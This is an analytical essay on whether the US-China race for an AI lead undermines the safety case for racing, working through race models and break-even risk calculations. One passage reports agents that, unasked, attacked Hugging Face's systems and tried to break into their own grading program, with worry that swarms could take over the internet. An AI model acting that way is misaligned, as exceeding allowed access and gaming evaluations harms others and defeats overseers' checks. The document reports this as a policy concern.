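# Does racing to keep an AI lead erode the safety advantage that justifies racing?

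## What does it mean to lead in AI, and why would a lead make AI safer?

American and Chinese companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many American officials and company heads believe the United States must stay ahead. Some of their reasons are military or economic. They also argue that American developers take more care with dangerous systems than Chinese developers do, so the world faces less risk if Americans build those systems first. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, restated this view in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he asked the industry to slow down and democracies to protect their lead over China. He had admitted that these two wishes are in tension in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology.

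### The competitors and what they compete for

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training one takes so many specialised chips and so much money that only a few companies can do it. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei counted Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among them, and possibly Meta and xAI. He thought DeepSeek, whose R1 model had just startled American investors, might be the first Chinese company to join them. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* lists more Chinese developers, including the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. These firms are inventive but earn little from AI. The six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Most of them release their best work as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

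The American and Chinese governments describe their aims differently. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, concentrates on spreading applications through industry. It does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Several Chinese chief executives say they want to build AGI, but Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing for other kinds of progress. Transformer's article lists these as efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical machines. American companies may therefore be hurrying to beat a rival whose goals they have partly misread.

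A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead in model capability, usually measured in months. 80,000 Hours puts the American lead at about six and a half months. A country can also lead in other ways. Stefan Bauschard, a writer on education and AI, points out in *The Race to What?* (2026) that one country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper that sketches two scenarios for that year, Anthropic separates model intelligence from adoption at home, distribution abroad and political resilience. It ranks intelligence first because it expects the strongest models to have the largest effect on the balance of power between states.

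Racing means developing AI faster than one otherwise would in order to gain or keep a lead over a rival. A company that works quickly because it hopes to cure diseases, or because customers are waiting, is not racing in this sense. A company that does race may be more concerned about a domestic competitor than a Chinese one.

### What could go wrong

Two dangers dominate the discussion. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Misuse means that people deliberately use a system to do harm, for instance through cyberattacks or bioterrorism.

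Amodei gives a small-scale example of the first danger. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack these targets, and they also tried to break into the program that was grading their work. The damage was minor. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet.

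Developers try to reduce these dangers by testing models before release, training them to refuse harmful requests, watching how people use them and holding back models that look unsafe. The safety gap is the difference between the leader and its rival in these practices, or in the resulting risk of disaster. A leader that tests twice as thoroughly as its rival may still run the greater risk, because its models can do more.

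### The safer-hands argument

The safer-hands argument is that the more careful party should build powerful AI first, and so should stay ahead. It contains two claims that need separate evidence, though its supporters usually present them as one.

One claim is that the leader is more careful. Anthropic grants in its May paper that growing numbers of Chinese researchers worry about AI risk, but argues that Chinese safety practices still fall short of those at American laboratories. It notes that few Chinese companies publish safety evaluations and that some Chinese models readily comply with malicious requests. It adds that releasing open-weight models increases the danger, because anyone who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards. Amodei put the point more strongly in September, writing in a passage quoted by Bauschard that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US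 companies are carefully preventing". (Alignment means making an AI system's aims match those of the people responsible for it.) That is hard to reconcile with his account of the summer, in which he reported that incidents like the one at Hugging Face, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies may be trying harder to prevent such failures, but they had not yet succeeded.

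The other claim is that a comfortable lead gives the leader time to work on safety. Amodei explained the reasoning to ChinaTalk. If America and China are level at every stage, each does best to keep pushing whatever the other does, unless there is very strong evidence of danger, because powerful AI has great economic and military value. Safety laws also become harder to pass, since opponents can say that China will jump ahead if America slows down, an argument Amodei called "absolutely correct". If America is two years ahead instead, it can use six months to make its own systems safe and still be in front. Spending the lead means using time gained by being ahead for safety work, which shortens the lead.

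Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the same case the year before in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. He expected capabilities to climb very fast once AI systems could do AI research themselves. A country with a healthy lead could then "cash in" part of it by delaying for some months or by moving a large share of its computing power to alignment research. A country only two months ahead would have no margin, and he thought it would almost certainly race on.

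Anthropic's paper applies this reasoning to both companies and governments. It warns that if Chinese laboratories are level or close behind, private firms in both countries will feel more pressure to release models faster and skip prudent pre-release safety measures. Governments could also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic gives this as a reason to build a lead of 12 to 24 months. In doing so, a leading developer admits that American caution depends partly on how close the rival is, which weakens any version of the argument that treats caution as a fixed national trait.

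Either claim could be true without the other. If American developers are more careful whatever the circumstances, it is better that they arrive first, even by a week. But if care comes from having time, a comfortable lead would give Chinese developers that time too, and the argument gives no reason to prefer an American lead. An American lead makes AI safer only when both claims hold to some degree and the leader chooses to use the time for safety. In Amodei's example of six months out of twenty-four, somebody would have to make that choice under commercial pressure.

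By September 2026 Amodei was asking for that choice. He proposed pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the research institute GovAI, quotes his warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead, which he wants kept "as large as possible". Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

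Supporters add that a lead gives the United States influence over how carefully other countries behave. Aschenbrenner wants America to use its lead to enforce safety norms, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation agreements, and Anthropic expects talks with Chinese experts to go best when the American advantage is large. Beijing's response to Amodei's essay was hostile. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who called such talk fearmongering that disrupts global AI governance, and an editorial in the state-run *Global Times* that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Leverage may still bring a reluctant government into negotiations, but Beijing does not see the American lead as a safety measure.

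### Who gains from the argument

Anthropic has a commercial interest in its own conclusion. In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, American AI is the backbone of the world economy, and Chinese firms do not compete for customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. Anthropic also recommends in the paper that the government promote American AI exports. Cheap Chinese models threaten to draw business away from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Aschenbrenner has also profited from the China theme. He founded a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

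Some evidence suggests that commercial interest does not fully explain the safer-hands argument. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that the company had barred majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world from accessing its models, which must lose it customers. The pacing that Amodei proposes would also restrict Anthropic. A company can believe an argument that benefits it financially, so commercial interest does not refute the safer-hands argument. But that interest is a good reason to look for evidence on the safety gap from outside the companies.

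### Reasons for leading that do not concern safety practice

Many people who want America to lead would want it even if Chinese laboratories tested their models just as well.

The most familiar reason for wanting a lead is military. Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to the technological edge that let an American-led coalition destroy the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. Anthropic points to an existing model, its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026 and which can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure before anyone else had the same tool. President Trump summarized the idea as "whoever wins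 AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

Some also fear that AI could strengthen authoritarian rule. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance, arrests and shootings, and those people can refuse. Powerful AI could remove this limit, and Anthropic points to the facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications in Xinjiang as an early form of what the CCP might do with it. Concentrated power is also a concern outside China. Kumari reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, names excessive power in the hands of one person or company as one of AI's two major risks, along with loss of control.

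Amodei's September essay gives both a safety reason and a political reason for leading. He writes that Chinese projects will run alignment risks, and that even if they avoid them, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily. Evidence that racing had closed the safety gap would refute the first reason but not the second, so someone who fears Chinese power more than careless engineering could accept that evidence and still want to race.

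The political reason for leading does require some safety, though. Bauschard objects that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but assumes, in China's case, that the same systems will obey the state that built them. A government cannot depend on a weapon it cannot control, so the military case for leading requires American systems to be controllable, whether or not they are safer than Chinese ones. Bauschard also doubts that a better model leads to military domination as directly as Amodei implies, since people still have to mine the minerals, build the drones and move them to the front.

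### Three ways to hold a lead

A country can stay ahead by moving faster, by slowing its rival or by keeping its know-how from leaking. Only moving faster is racing.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can widen its lead by moving faster or by holding its rival back. He thought some acceleration would be necessary, but that the more a country relies on it, the less time it has to be careful. Holding the rival back widens the gap without using up that time, so he supports export controls that restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. In written testimony to the Senate, Anthropic's witness likewise treated access to those chips as the most important factor the United States can control.

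Leaks shrink a lead by helping followers catch up. The best-known channel is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the broader term "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind the leader. A follower can copy efficiency gains the leader has already proved, train on the same specialised data at lower cost, read about promising techniques in blog posts, or steal secrets. Laboratories can close some of these channels by improving security and detecting the fraudulent accounts used to collect outputs for distillation, but they can do little to stop researchers from talking about their work at parties.

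Anthropic's May paper recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and exports of American AI. None of these requires American laboratories to build models faster, so supporters of the safer-hands argument can reject racing without contradicting themselves. In Washington, however, people often use the same argument to call for faster development. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, as arguing from a lead of six to nine months that "every month counts". The measures that Qian found under discussion combined chip controls and limits on distillation with a push for faster AI development at home.

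Critics of the safer-hands argument object that moving fast enough to stay ahead reduces the testing and oversight that made a country's developers safer than their rivals. If they are right, racing shrinks the safety gap that was the reason for racing.

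## How could racing for a lead destroy the reason for racing?

People usually state the self-undermining argument in a sentence or two, which hides how many separate claims it needs. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. The leader is more careful than its rival, so the world runs less risk if the leader builds powerful AI first. That is a reason for the leader to race.
2. Racing means developing AI faster than one otherwise would.
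3. Developing AI faster makes the leader less careful.
4. Racing does not make the rival less careful by the same amount or more.
5. So racing shrinks the safety gap, which was the reason for racing.
6. The danger added by the leader's lost care is greater than the danger avoided by making the leader more likely to build first.
7. So racing raises the risk of disaster that the leader hoped to lower.

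A critic who proves only step 5 has shown that racing brings a smaller safety benefit than its supporters promised. To show that racing makes the world less safe, the critic has to continue the argument to step 7.

### What each step needs

The opening claim applies only if somebody is racing for the sake of safety and there is a real safety gap at the start. If American developers were never more careful than their rivals, the safer-hands argument fails before racing can undermine it.

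Step 2 is a definition, but it means the argument does not apply to export controls, better security, or haste unrelated to a rival.

Most of the disagreement concerns the claim that developing AI faster means taking less care. Amodei, who wants America to lead, accepts it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain when to expect it. Careful development takes time and money for testing, which a company could instead spend on releasing a more capable system sooner. A company therefore gives up the most by being careful when the reward for being first is large. That reward may be small, since in many markets latecomers do better by copying the front-runner's research and learning from its experience.

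The claim also depends on outside checks being weak. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that drug companies compete hard to reach the market but rarely cut safety to do so. Regulators must approve each drug, courts can impose enormous damages, and doctors and patients prefer medicines with a proven record. Most AI systems face no comparable approval process, and customers struggle to judge how safe they are.

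Critics can unknowingly make it true by definition that racing erodes safety. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) at one point describes racing as investing heavily in AI while giving safety a lower priority. Under that definition, racing always reduces safety, but a developer that speeds up by buying more chips and still runs all its usual tests isn't racing. If racing just means going faster, critics have to show that it makes developers less careful.

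Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they also present a serious argument for it. Researchers may need very capable models to learn how to control them, and such models might eventually do alignment research themselves. In that case, slowing down would slow safety work too. This is a good reason to build stronger models at some point, but a weak reason to rush from each model to the next. A laboratory that spends three extra months studying its newest model has a stronger model to learn from and more time for safety research.

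Step 4 includes a claim about the rival that is easy to overlook. If Chinese developers also hurry, they might drop even more precautions than American ones, which would widen the safety gap. But a developer that does little testing has little to cut, so if Anthropic is right about how few Chinese companies publish safety evaluations, the leader probably has more precautions to drop.

### Where the argument came from

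According to Transformer, China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology companies and defense circles began to warn of a contest. Within months, two Cambridge researchers examined the subject in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018). They considered the risks of an actual race and of talking about AI development as a race, including an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They treated the race as at least partly real, since companies were already competing for a small pool of talented researchers.

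Talk of an AI race can do harm before anyone speeds up. It can persuade legislators to leave companies alone, or persuade the other country that it has to race. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that the story of an "AI arms race" was itself creating significant new risks. A more recent set of essays from Cambridge, described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, warns that the race framing can become self-fulfilling even if it is inaccurate.

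Other researchers studied the competition itself. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a formal model of rivals who give up safety to finish first, and Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to companies. All of these researchers warned that racing is dangerous. But the argument that racing is self-defeating on safety grounds applies only to people who race for the sake of safety, and they became prominent only later. In a 2025 post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz dates the rise of the current case for racing to 2024 and credits two essays, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*.

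Critics then began to argue from the racers' own assumptions, as Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman did in *The Manhattan Trap* and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did after them. They accept for the sake of argument that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, and that rivals are racing or will race. They conclude that racing would still greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, including for the likely winner.

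### How speed could lower safety

Most obviously, racing shortens testing. A developer trying to release a model before its rival has fewer weeks to look for dangerous behavior and more reason to go ahead when tests turn up something worrying. Askell and colleagues count the willingness to delay a release or abandon a project as part of responsible development, and a company can lose that willingness even if it still runs all its tests. Grey and Segerie describe how cuts to testing could spread. One company cuts its safety testing to move faster, the others do the same to keep up, and all of them end up with less testing and roughly the same position as before.

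Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing would also reduce the time the whole world has to work on alignment before superintelligence arrives.

Racing can also shift people and computing power from safety research to training the next model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to reports that OpenAI broke a promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured. The team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI disbanded it in 2024. Competition is a plausible reason, though not the only one.

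The effect of secrecy on safety is harder to judge. Rivals can copy whatever a developer publishes, so racing encourages secrecy, which Rendall and colleagues worry would make it harder for the public to debate the risks. Outside researchers also cannot find faults in systems they know nothing about. But secrecy helps a leader stay ahead without building any faster, and developers can keep their training methods private while publishing their safety research. Amodei told ChinaTalk he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. Similarly, during the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

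Racing may also damage cooperation with the rival. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting there complained that the plan's opening line on global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but it suggests how American rhetoric could make Chinese AI more dangerous. Amodei told ChinaTalk that treaties might make things only 10% safer, but that countries should "absolutely seize that 10%".

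Regulation matters because a law can slow all the competing companies at once, as Amodei also told ChinaTalk. A law binds OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI equally, so each can take precautions knowing the others must do the same. But nobody can impose a law on both America and China. Rendall and colleagues count the Trump administration among those who oppose regulation for fear of falling behind. If that fear defeats a law, American companies will go on undercutting one another on safety, including in markets where no Chinese company competes.

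Finally, fear of losing could make people accept more danger. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Hendrycks and his co-authors think similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. A laboratory could then complete every test, learn that its system was dangerous, and still go ahead.

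A successful race might reverse some of this damage. Askell and colleagues note, from earlier work on research competition, that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed when it is far ahead. A leader could therefore be careless while the race is close and careful again once it is well ahead. That depends on the sprint ending, and Askell and colleagues warn that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies keep speeding up to stay ahead and the race never ends.

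### Less care, a smaller gap and more risk

If racing does reduce safety, the leader may become less safe, its safety advantage over rivals may shrink, or the total risk of disaster may rise. Each can happen without the others, though people often treat them as the same result.

Total risk here means the chance that whoever builds powerful AI first causes a disaster. If the leader builds first with probability p, then:

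Total risk = p × (leader's risk) + (1 − p) × (rival's risk)

Take some invented numbers. Without racing, the leader has a 60% chance of building first. Its system would cause a disaster 10% of the time and the rival's 30% of the time. Total risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30%, which is 18%. Now let the leader race, with different effects on each side:

| What happens | Leader's chance of building first | Leader's risk | Rival's risk | Safety gap (points) | Total risk |
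|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody races | 60% | 10% | 30% | 20 | 18% |
| Leader races and loses a little care | 90% | 12% | 30% | 18 | 13.8% |
| Leader races and both sides lose a lot of care | 90% | 17% | 40% | 23 | 19.3% |
| Leader races but shares its safety methods | 90% | 10% | 20% | 10 | 11% |
| Rival speeds up just as much, and only the rival loses care | 60% | 10% | 40% | 30 | 22% |

If the leader becomes slightly less careful, its safety advantage over its rival shrinks, but total risk falls because the leader is now much more likely to build first. If both sides become much less careful, total risk rises even though the leader's safety advantage has grown. Sharing safety methods halves that advantage without making the leader any less safe, and everyone benefits. If the rival matches the leader's speed, total risk rises even though the leader is as careful as before.

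The safety gap is therefore a poor measure of whether racing was a good idea. It compares the leader with the rival, but judging the race requires comparing a world with it to a world without it. Mateusz similarly argues that America could end a race more powerful relative to China and still be worse off than if it had chosen another strategy.

### The break-even point

How much care can the leader lose before racing does more harm than good? Let p0 be the leader's chance of building first without racing, and p1 its chance with racing. Let a be the leader's risk of disaster without racing, x its risk with racing, and b the rival's risk. Assume for now that racing does not change b.

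Total risk is p0·a + (1 − p0)·b without racing and p1·x + (1 − p1)·b with it. Racing raises total risk when:

p1·x + (1 − p1)·b > p0·a + (1 − p0)·b

Subtracting (1 − p1)·b from both sides and dividing by p1 gives:

x > a(p0/p1) + b(p1 − p0)/p1

With the same invented numbers (p0 = 0.6, p1 = 0.9, a = 10%, b = 30%), racing cuts total risk from 18% to 12% if the leader stays just as careful. If racing raises the leader's own risk by more than 6.7 percentage points, from 10% to above 16.7%, the world would have been safer without the race.

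In 100 such contests, the leader would win 60 without racing and 90 with it. In the 60 it would have won anyway, racing raises the leader's risk from 10% to 16.7%, which adds four disasters. In the 30 extra wins, the leader's 16.7% risk replaces the rival's 30%, which prevents four.

At the break-even point, the leader is still 13.3 points safer than its rival, so racing can backfire even while the leader can truthfully call itself the more careful developer. If the rival's risk does not change, racing lowers total risk only if more than p0/p1 of the original gap survives. Here p0/p1 is two thirds, so racing raises total risk if it removes more than a third of the gap.

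If a leader would probably win without racing, even a small loss of care can cancel the safety benefit of racing. If its chance of winning without racing were 85% instead of 60%, the break-even would fall to 11.1%. At 30%, it would rise to 23.3%. The safety case for racing therefore weakens as a country's chance of winning without it rises.

If the race also makes the rival hurry, its risk might rise from 30% to 40%. The leader's extra speed still helps it win, but the 10% of cases in which the rival wins are now more dangerous. The leader's break-even risk becomes (18% − 0.1 × 40%)/0.9, or 15.6%. At that point racing no longer reduces the danger, even though the gap in risk has widened from 20 points to 24.4. The wider gap would still seem to strengthen the case for an American lead.

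### What the sum leaves out

The calculation stops when somebody builds powerful AI, but the other side would probably build it too. If both systems are built and their risks are independent, the unhurried figures give a 37% chance of at least one disaster, whoever comes first. Arriving first then improves safety only if the leader can use its position to make the rival's system safer or to protect the world from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that some risks could appear long after the first AGI.

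It also assumes that the leader controls its chance of winning. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, but think that the American narrative of a race could push it into one. If the rival sped up enough to bring the leader's chance back to 60%, the break-even risk would fall to 10%, the leader's original risk, and any loss of care would make the world less safe.

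The calculation counts only disasters, so it ignores the political reason for leading. If someone who fears Chinese domination counted a Chinese win as 20 extra percentage points of risk, b would be 50% and the break-even would rise to 23.3%. At that level the actual chance of disaster would be 24%, up from 18%, and this person would be willing to accept it. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of having powerful AI sooner and the danger that the race itself starts a war, which Rendall and colleagues regard as one of its main risks.

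Nobody knows the real values of a and b, and estimates of the chance of an AI disaster vary enormously. But the rule about the surviving share of the gap doesn't depend on them. Applying it requires judging how much racing improves the leader's chances and what fraction of its safety advantage the leader gives up. Both are hard to judge, but easier than the chance of a disaster.

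## How much safety does a developer give up when a rival is close?

Whether racing passes the break-even point depends on how much care the leader gives up, which probably depends on how close the rival is. The best-known attempt to work this out is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model of rivals racing to build the first powerful AI. The model first appeared in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

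### How the model works

Each team has a capability, a number that stands for its skill and resources. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so:

score = capability − safety level

The team with the highest score builds powerful AI first. Its safety level is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The other teams' precautions don't affect the outcome, because those teams never finish.

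Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Enmity measures how bad it is for a team if another team wins, so a rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

All the teams have the same preferences and differ only in capability, so any safety gap between them comes from the lead, not from national character or company culture.

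### A narrow lead and a wide one

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is 0.2 points ahead. Enmity is 0.8, so each team values the other's success at 0.2.

If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. The follower would then win and succeed almost 30% of the time, for an expected payoff of almost 0.3. If it didn't cut, the leader would win and succeed half the time. The follower gets 0.2 when the leader succeeds, so its expected payoff would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and it would do better to cut.

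The leader expects this, so it lowers its own safety to 0.25, where the follower no longer gains by overtaking. To win, the follower would have to drop to 0.05, which is worth 0.05 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05).

The same reasoning works for any lead. If the leader's safety level is s, overtaking is worth s − lead to the follower, and holding back is worth (1 − enmity) × s. These are equal when:

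leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

This is an equilibrium, meaning neither team gains by changing only its own choice. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. With a lead of 0.6, its safety level is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. Once the lead reaches 0.8, the leader takes every precaution.

These percentages come from invented inputs and an extreme scale, on which a team with no precautions always causes a disaster, so they are not forecasts. The useful result is how safety changes with the lead. At an enmity of 0.8, the leader gives up 0.125 of safety for every 0.1 of lead it loses, until it has no safety left.

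If both teams took every precaution, the leader would still win and both would be better off. The leader gives up safety only to avoid being overtaken, because it knows the follower would be tempted to cut precautions if both were fully safe.

The model supports Amodei's view that a comfortable lead allows a developer to be careful. It also shows how racing could erode that care, as critics argue, because the leader's care disappears as its lead does. But it assumes that teams can speed up during the race only by dropping precautions, not by buying more chips or hiring better engineers. If a country widened its lead by some other means, such as export controls, the formula would predict more safety.

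### What makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues then average the danger over many possible races. In each race, every team's capability is a random number between zero and some upper limit. A higher limit makes skill matter more, because teams differ more in capability while dropping every precaution still gains a team only one point. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, in four kinds of race.

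| Race | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| The same, with enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| The same as the first, with five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| The same as the first, with capabilities from 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Enmity raises the danger because a team that hates losing will accept more risk to avoid it. When skill counts for more, cutting safety is less likely to change who wins, so teams have less reason to cut it.

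Adding teams usually raises the danger. In a race among five equally ignorant teams, each would win only one time in five, so it rarely suffers the consequences of its own carelessness, and any gain in speed helps it against four rivals. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result in a different model, where companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed. Beyond a certain market size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

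However, adding teams can make the race safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

In the formula, the leader's safety depends on the nearest rival, wherever it is. A six-month American lead over China does not give the leading American company a six-month margin if another American company is a few weeks behind. The leading company could cut safety just as far if China had no AI industry.

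### Watching the rival closely

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge can be dangerous, and they called this "the curse of too much information". The effect is easiest to see by following one strong team.

In the race in the first row of the table, a team with a capability of 1.8 out of a possible 2 chooses a safety level of 0.9 if it knows only its own capability, because it can guess that it is probably ahead. If it learns that its rival is at 1.6, its safety level falls to 0.2. If it learns instead that its rival is at 0.8 or below, its safety level rises by only 0.1, to 1.

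Learning a rival's capability can make a weak team act more safely. A team with a capability of 0.6 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.3, because it fears that it is behind. If it learns that its rival is at 0.1, it raises its safety level to 0.5. Whether such knowledge makes races more dangerous on average therefore depends on how often rivals are close and how often they are far apart. When enmity is high, the harm from close races outweighs the benefit from uneven ones. When enmity is low and skill matters little, races can be safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own. In every case, races are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

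Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager let a weaker team sometimes win and vary how decisive a small advantage is. They found that if a small advantage almost guarantees victory, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. If luck matters more, public knowledge is safer, because teams that are clearly behind stop competing and teams that are close gain little by cutting corners. In one of their simulations, the switch comes roughly where an advantage of 0.2 in score gives a 77% chance of winning.

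Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. America hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would have prevented some of that haste. Information had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957. President Eisenhower had given America's own satellite a low priority, but he sped it up after this public demonstration that the Soviet Union was ahead, and America launched one four months later. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

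An American laboratory today is somewhere between these cases. It often learns how close its rivals have come by testing Chinese open-weight models, but it knows much less about what Chinese developers have not released. If it bases its precautions on the latest test, it will drop precautions when a strong Chinese model appears, even if the model was distilled and its makers could not have overtaken anyone. Ignoring these tests would not solve the problem, since a leader that knows little about its rival may assume the worst, as the US Air Force did. A leader could avoid both problems by committing to a set of precautions before it learns how close the rival is.

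### Why the follower may cut more than the leader

Armstrong and colleagues are mainly interested in the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues also work out how careful the follower is in the same model. When both teams know each other's capabilities and the highest score always wins:

follower's safety level = (1 − enmity) × leader's safety level

The follower is always less careful than the leader, unless enmity is zero. When both teams become less careful, the safety gap between them can shrink, stay the same or widen, depending on the cause.

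| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Follower's safety level | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

If the lead stays at 0.6 and enmity rises from 0.3 to 0.8, both teams become less careful, but the follower loses more than twice as much safety as the leader, so the safety gap between them doubles. With a lead of 0.2, both teams lose equal amounts of safety as enmity rises, and the gap stays at 0.20. Racing doesn't close the safety gap in either case, but it makes the winner more likely to cause a disaster.

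A shrinking lead, by contrast, narrows the safety gap between leader and follower. If enmity stays at 0.8 and the lead falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the leader's safety level drops by 0.50 and the follower's by only 0.10, because the follower had little left to cut. The gap falls from 0.60 to 0.20, so in this case the critics are right that a close race erodes the leader's safety advantage.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity might be high. The countries may already be rivals, or the technology may give the winner so much power that losing to anyone would be dangerous. The second reason is a problem for people who justify racing by saying the winner will dominate everyone else. If Chinese leaders believe them, losing looks worse to China, and enmity rises on both sides.

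In the original model, the loser's carelessness harms nobody, because only the winner builds anything. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster too. This makes the race more dangerous, partly because the loser is usually the more reckless side. Each side also benefits less from its own care, since the other can still cause a disaster, so both take even fewer precautions.

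They also let some countries mind a disaster more than others. They expect democracies to mind more than autocracies, because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. A democracy then takes fewer precautions when racing against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it has to respond when its rival cuts corners. This is close to the self-undermining argument. If China is less careful, as supporters of the safer-hands argument believe, its carelessness makes America less careful too. However, nobody has shown that the Chinese and American governments differ in this way about AI.

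*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two countries that can use a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. The most dangerous follower is hostile and fairly close but still behind, because it can win only by cutting corners. A follower that is far behind gives up on winning, and one that is only moderately hostile has little reason to gamble. If the hostile follower catches up, it no longer needs to gamble and the shared risk falls. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, danger always rises as the follower closes in.

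The American policy of keeping China behind might reduce the danger if the lead is long enough to make China give up. Having no lead might also reduce it, but a lead of a few months over a hostile and capable rival could be the most dangerous of the three. It is uncertain whether China is such a rival, because its developers may not be racing for AGI.

### An experiment with people

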